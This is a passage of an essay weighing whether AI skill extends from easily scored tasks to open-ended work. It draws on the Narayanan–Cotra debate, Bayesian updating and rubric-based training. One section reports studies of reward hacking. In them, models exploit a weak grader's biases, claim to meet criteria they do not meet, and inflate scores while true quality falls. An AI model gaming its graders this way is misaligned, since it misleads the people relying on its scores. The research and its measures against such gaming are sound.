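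Persuasion is the hardest case for the claim about transfer. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, general models beat elite debaters, but that skill may not have transferred from other kinds of training. Companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which may be close to practice at persuasion.

The objection depends most on the claim that skill doesn't transfer well between fields. If it did, AI could learn in fields where feedback is easy to get and then work in fields where it isn't. The best direct evidence, from training a model on mathematics alone, is mixed.

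*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* discusses a related obstacle, the harm errors can do. In it, Narayanan tells Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, that tools for writing research reports are more useful than shopping agents. A person can read a bad report and discard it, but a bad purchase has already cost money. A lost game of self-play uses only computing time. A task can therefore have quick, clear feedback and still be hard to learn by trial and error.

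### Why the list keeps growing

One argument is that AI beats humans in a growning number of domains, so the boundary between what humans do better and what machines do better isn't fixed. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* notes that until recently people did far better than machines at recognising objects in photographs, common-sense reasoning and the bar exam. It describes the list of things machines can't do as "retreating into squishier, hard-to-measure domains". *AI Finds A Way* adds examples outside games and exams, such as controlling the plasma in fusion reactors and making data centres run better.

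The cheap-feedback objection also predicts the retreat towards tasks that are hard to measure. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* itself observes that the easier something is to measure, the easier it is to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it tends to resemble complex professional work. Both sides therefore accept much the same pattern but disagree about whether AI will get past it.

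A longer list can have several causes, and they predict different things.

| Why the list might grow | What we should then see | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks acquire checkers | AI improves soon after someone builds a checker or an archive, and stays poor at tasks without one | Programming contests and formal proofs fit this |
| Systems become more general | One model improves at tasks that nobody trained it for or built a checker for | Persuasion and unfamiliar puzzle games may fit, but outsiders don't know what the models practised |
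| People notice successes and overlook failures | AI does much worse on a list of tasks fixed in advance than news reports suggest | GPT-6 Astra settled 2 of 68 Erdős conjectures at the first attempt |

All of these probably contribute to the growth. If it comes mostly from new checkers, it should slow when developers reach tasks that nobody can build a checker for, whereas it should continue if systems are becoming more general.

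To separate the causes, researchers could choose a varied list of tasks in advance, including some with no checker. Experts would judge the results without knowing whether a person or an AI system had produced them, and the researchers would publish every failure. Improvement on the tasks without checkers would be evidence of generality, provided the developers hadn't trained on similar ones. Cotra points out that outsiders can't currently verify this, which is one reason good tests of transfer are rare.

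Adding a task to the list also doesn't mean that AI can do it reliably. An agent that scores 70% might complete the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task. A company could give an agent the tasks it always completes, but it would have to check everything an unpredictable agent did. In his keynote, Narayanan reported that across the models his team tested, which were released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

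A task may also look impossible to score only because the attempts are too poor to compare. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a programming task with 14 requirements. Early models were so far from a correct solution that the requirements could hardly separate better attempts from worse ones. Once models wrote partial solutions, the same requirements separated them well. The essay suggests that progress on research ideas could be hidden in the same way. That is possible, but the programming task always had definite requirements, and nobody has written such a list for a good research idea.

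### How much each success should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, helps to show where the two sides disagree. It is simplest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true / probability of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the claim that superhuman skill will extend to open-ended tasks, so the odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. AI then succeeds in ten more domains that have checkers. Even sceptics expected most of these successes, so each was perhaps 84% likely if the claim is true and 80% likely if it is false, a ratio of 1.05:

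0.43 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 0.70

These odds correspond to a probability of about 41%. Now suppose AI succeeds at something that sceptics had named in advance as impossible. If this was 40% likely when the claim is true and 10% likely when it is false, the ratio is 4:

0.70 × 4 ≈ 2.8

The probability is now about 74%. One success that sceptics had ruled out moved the estimate more than ten that they had expected.

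All of these ratios are assumptions, and most of the dispute is about what they should be.

| Assumption | After ten successes with checkers | After the success that sceptics ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios of 1.05 and 4, as above | 41% | 74% |
| The ten successes have one shared cause and count as one | 31% | 64% |
| Successes with checkers count for nothing, and the other has a ratio of 1.5 | 30% | 39% |
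| Each success with a checker has a ratio of 1.2, and the other has a ratio of 4 | 73% | 91% |

There is a strong case for counting the ten successes as fewer than ten pieces of evidence. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the successes are independent, but many used similar training methods on similar tasks. Once such a method has worked on nine similar tasks, success on a tenth adds little evidence.

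Neither of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions has failed so far, so the success that sceptics ruled out is still hypothetical here too. Failures should lower the estimate too, but it is hard to count them against a claim with no date, because AI might always succeed later. Anyone who wants failures to count has to give a date by which they expect success.

### Giving open-ended work a score

Developers are trying to create feedback where none exists. Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* describes the company's attempts to make strategic decisions easier to check by splitting them into parts, tracing claims to their sources and testing answers for consistency. This is the company's account of its plans and doesn't show how well they work.

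A more widely tested method uses a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, together with a model grader, a language model that decides whether an answer meets them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, applied it to medical and scientific questions:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria.
2. Each criterion gets a weight, such as 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if it is important and 0.3 if it is optional.
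3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
4. A model grader scores each answer.
5. Training makes the better-scoring answers more probable.

One version of the method calculates:

score = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose a question about chest pain has an essential criterion (tell the patient to call an ambulance), an important one (mention a possible heart attack) and an optional one (use plain language). An answer that meets only the essential and optional criteria scores 1.3 out of 2.0, or 65%. In the version that worked best, the grader read the rubric but gave one overall rating.

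Gunjal and colleagues tested the trained models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Training with rubrics raised scores by up to 31% over training on a plain 1–10 rating. It also raised scores by up to 7% on difficult multiple-choice science questions, which have definite answers.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
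| Plain rating by a model grader | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics helped even when the model that wrote them had no reference answer. But that model was stronger than the one being trained, so the rubrics could have passed on knowledge the stronger model already had. The experiment doesn't show that rubrics can take the strongest model beyond the best humans when no answer is known.

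Simulated workplaces, such as the one in *OSWorld 2.0*, also create feedback, and agents can practise in them without harming anyone. Files and forms are easy to copy, but people are harder to simulate. A program can check whether an agent filled in a refund form correctly, but whether the simulated customer comes back depends on the designers' assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that organisations rely on a lot of unwritten knowledge, which developers can't easily put into a simulation.

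### How models exploit imperfect graders

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a model grader's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Biases in scoring include preferences for long answers, flattery, or answers that claim to be correct. Reward hacking happens when training raises the score by exploiting these biases while the true quality stays the same or falls. *AI Finds A Way* gives the example of a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and so might hide things in the wrong cupboards.

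Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happened. They trained models with one grader, then asked three stronger models to check the criteria for which that grader had begun to give credit:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

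| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weaker grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was false. The model's HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain. The grader often gave credit when an answer met only one part of a two-part criterion, or credited the answer with a point it never made.

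Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to train their models and to grade them on HealthBench. Their 31% gain may therefore come partly from exploiting the grader, although this can't explain the gain on multiple-choice questions. Grades from the three stronger models are also imperfect, but they agreed with human grades about as well as human graders agree with each other.

Even a good grader can't correct for a bad rubric. When a model was trained with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred it to the original model, but judges without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a simpler case, in which a rubric checks only whether an answer names the right capital, so an answer that also includes a false statement can still earn the full reward.

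Models can also earn credit by claiming to have met the criteria. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model that was told not to reward such claims alone regraded answers containing them. The average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42, though some of the drop may have come from the grader being stricter in general.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests a partial remedy. At each training step, the method ignores a random selection of the criteria, so the model can't exploit the same weaknesses every time. This raised scores from a separate, stronger grader by up to 3% on hard medical questions and 7% on research questions. The gains are modest, and the method can't supply a criterion that the rubric never contained.

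How much an imperfect grader matters also depends on how hard a system searches for a high score. Reddy M and Karmakar analyse a system that makes many attempts and keeps the one its grader likes best. In their simplest model, quality and scores both follow bell curves, and:

average true quality of the chosen attempt = *ρ* × average score of the highest-scoring attempt

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the grader's scores and true quality, and both sides are in standard deviations from the average. Picking the best of 4 attempts with a perfect checker is about as good as picking the best of 31 with a grader with *ρ* = 0.5.

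When a grader is imperfect, searching through more candidates can make the results worse. In a small programming experiment, Reddy M and Karmakar compared a checker that ran each program with a crude learned grader that looked only at surface features. With 2,048 programs to choose from, the checker's choices had an average quality of 0.83 out of 1. The quality of the learned grader's choices peaked at about 512 programs and fell to 0.10 at 2,048, even as the scores it gave them kept rising, because the extra searching mainly found programs that it scored too highly.

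Updating a grader with occasional real results can keep it more accurate. In another of their experiments, training against a fixed grader reduced true performance by 90%. When they kept updating the same grader with real results from a 10% sample, true performance was six times as high as with the fixed grader. The experiments were small, but they suggest that developers get more out of scarce real results by using them to correct a grader. In medicine or economic policy, collecting real results for even a 10% sample could take years.

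### Learning from fewer attempts

The AI Futures Project questions whether AI will always need so much feedback. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades. The group thinks this is probably because people are more data-efficient, meaning they learn more from each example. It sees no reason why AI should stay less efficient. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, so a system that learned even a little from each one could learn a lot about people.

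A teenager also comes to the first driving lesson with some sixteen years of experience of seeing and moving. But a general model also comes to a new task with a great deal of earlier training, so the comparison still supports the group's main point. A system with the right background might need only a few examples.

Better data efficiency reduces the number of attempts, but it doesn't make each attempt faster:

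total time = number of rounds × time per round

If finding a treatment takes five consecutive rounds of ten-year trials, a system that needed only one round would cut the time from 50 years to ten. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that valuable knowledge often requires experiments on people or organisations, from drug tests to economic policy, and that societies probably won't and shouldn't let AI developers scale these up quickly. AI could save time by choosing better experiments or learning more from old records, but observing a drug's effects after ten years would still take ten years.

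Showing that a system is safe can also take longer than training it. A car that learned to drive in 20 hours would still need a long record on the road to show that it was safer than human drivers.

Data efficiency could therefore matter most in work where feedback arrives after weeks or months, such as managing a project. A person gets such feedback only a few dozen times in a career and still learns from it. An AI system that learned equally well from each result could learn from thousands of projects, if their owners agreed to share the data.

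### Checkable domains that matter in themselves

AI doesn't need to master open-ended work to have large effects. In cybersecurity, an attacker either gains access to a computer or doesn't, so developers can score attempts automatically and let models practise on simulated networks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, uses a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Success on this test would fit the objection that AI's successes depend on easily obtained feedback, but it would still worry anyone who runs a similar network. The simulation could overstate the danger, because a real network may have staff who notice the attack and respond.

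Cotra distinguishes the time when AI could replace every job from the time when it first has explosive consequences somewhere. Cautious employers and regulated professions will delay full replacement, but they don't restrain people who want to cause harm. Progress in a few domains with good checkers could be enough to produce the consequences that concern her.

Narayanan replies that defenders can automate their work too. He would like researchers to measure regularly whether attackers or defenders gain more as AI improves. The American defence research agency DARPA did something similar in a contest that ended in 2016, in which automated systems attacked and defended each other. Narayanan told Cotra that he saw no evidence yet of a shift towards attackers, but that such a shift might justify slowing development.

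AI research may be another example. In his 2026 keynote, Narayanan accepted that AI systems might soon greatly improve the speed and efficiency of their successors, since both are easy to verify. He doubts that this would make the successors creative, but faster and less expensive AI would matter even if he is right.

### What would count against each side

Each side can explain away almost any result. If AI succeeds at a new task, an objector can look for the source of feedback afterwards and conclude that feedback was easy to get all along. Someone persuaded by the growing list of successes can say of any failure that AI will succeed at that task later.

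Narayanan says it would count against his view that the outside world limits the speed of AI development if training on games greatly improved performance on open-ended tasks, or if developers built truly convincing simulations. Cotra asked about an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding but was too slow and expensive to sell, and Narayanan said this would be "super convincing". He would also change many of his views if AI companies were rapidly giving their own systems broad authority, such as the power to lead teams and move significant amounts of money.

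The evidence so far does not meet the tests that outsiders can observe. General models have learned unfamiliar puzzle games, but those games still have fixed rules and quick scoring. In June 2026, agents failed most of the long office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*.

Words such as "convincing" leave room for argument. Narayanan accepts this because he thinks a claim as broad as his can't be reduced to a yes-or-no forecasting question. He proposes that each side collect many predictions and that people then judge which view better matches events. This is reasonable, but the two sides would have to agree on the judges beforehand, or each could decide in its own favour.

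In its 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the AI Futures Project expected AI to start a cycle of improving itself within 2 to 10 years and to become capable enough to overcome the limits they describe. If this hasn't happened by 2035, the group will have been wrong about the timing. If AI still needs far more practice than people to learn a new skill by then, the group's reply about data efficiency will look weak too.

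*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* suggests an earlier sign, which is whether language models' judgement improves with each generation. If it does, AI could soon surpass humans at work such as corporate strategy, as it did at chess. But language models may have made only one large advance in judgement, which companies have since applied more widely and with more computing power. Surpassing humans at such work might then require another breakthrough, which could be many years away. The author doesn't know which is true.

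Researchers could look for this difference by giving each new generation of models fresh decisions from real companies or research groups. Experienced people would work on the same decisions, and judges would compare the answers without knowing who wrote them. If AI overtook the people without training on similar judgements, that would seriously weaken the objection that its successes depend on easily obtained feedback. The reply that the list of successes keeps growing would be seriously weakened if AI's scores in mathematics and programming rose for years while the judges saw no improvement. Because judges can prefer a plan that later fails, the researchers would also have to follow some of the decisions for several years.
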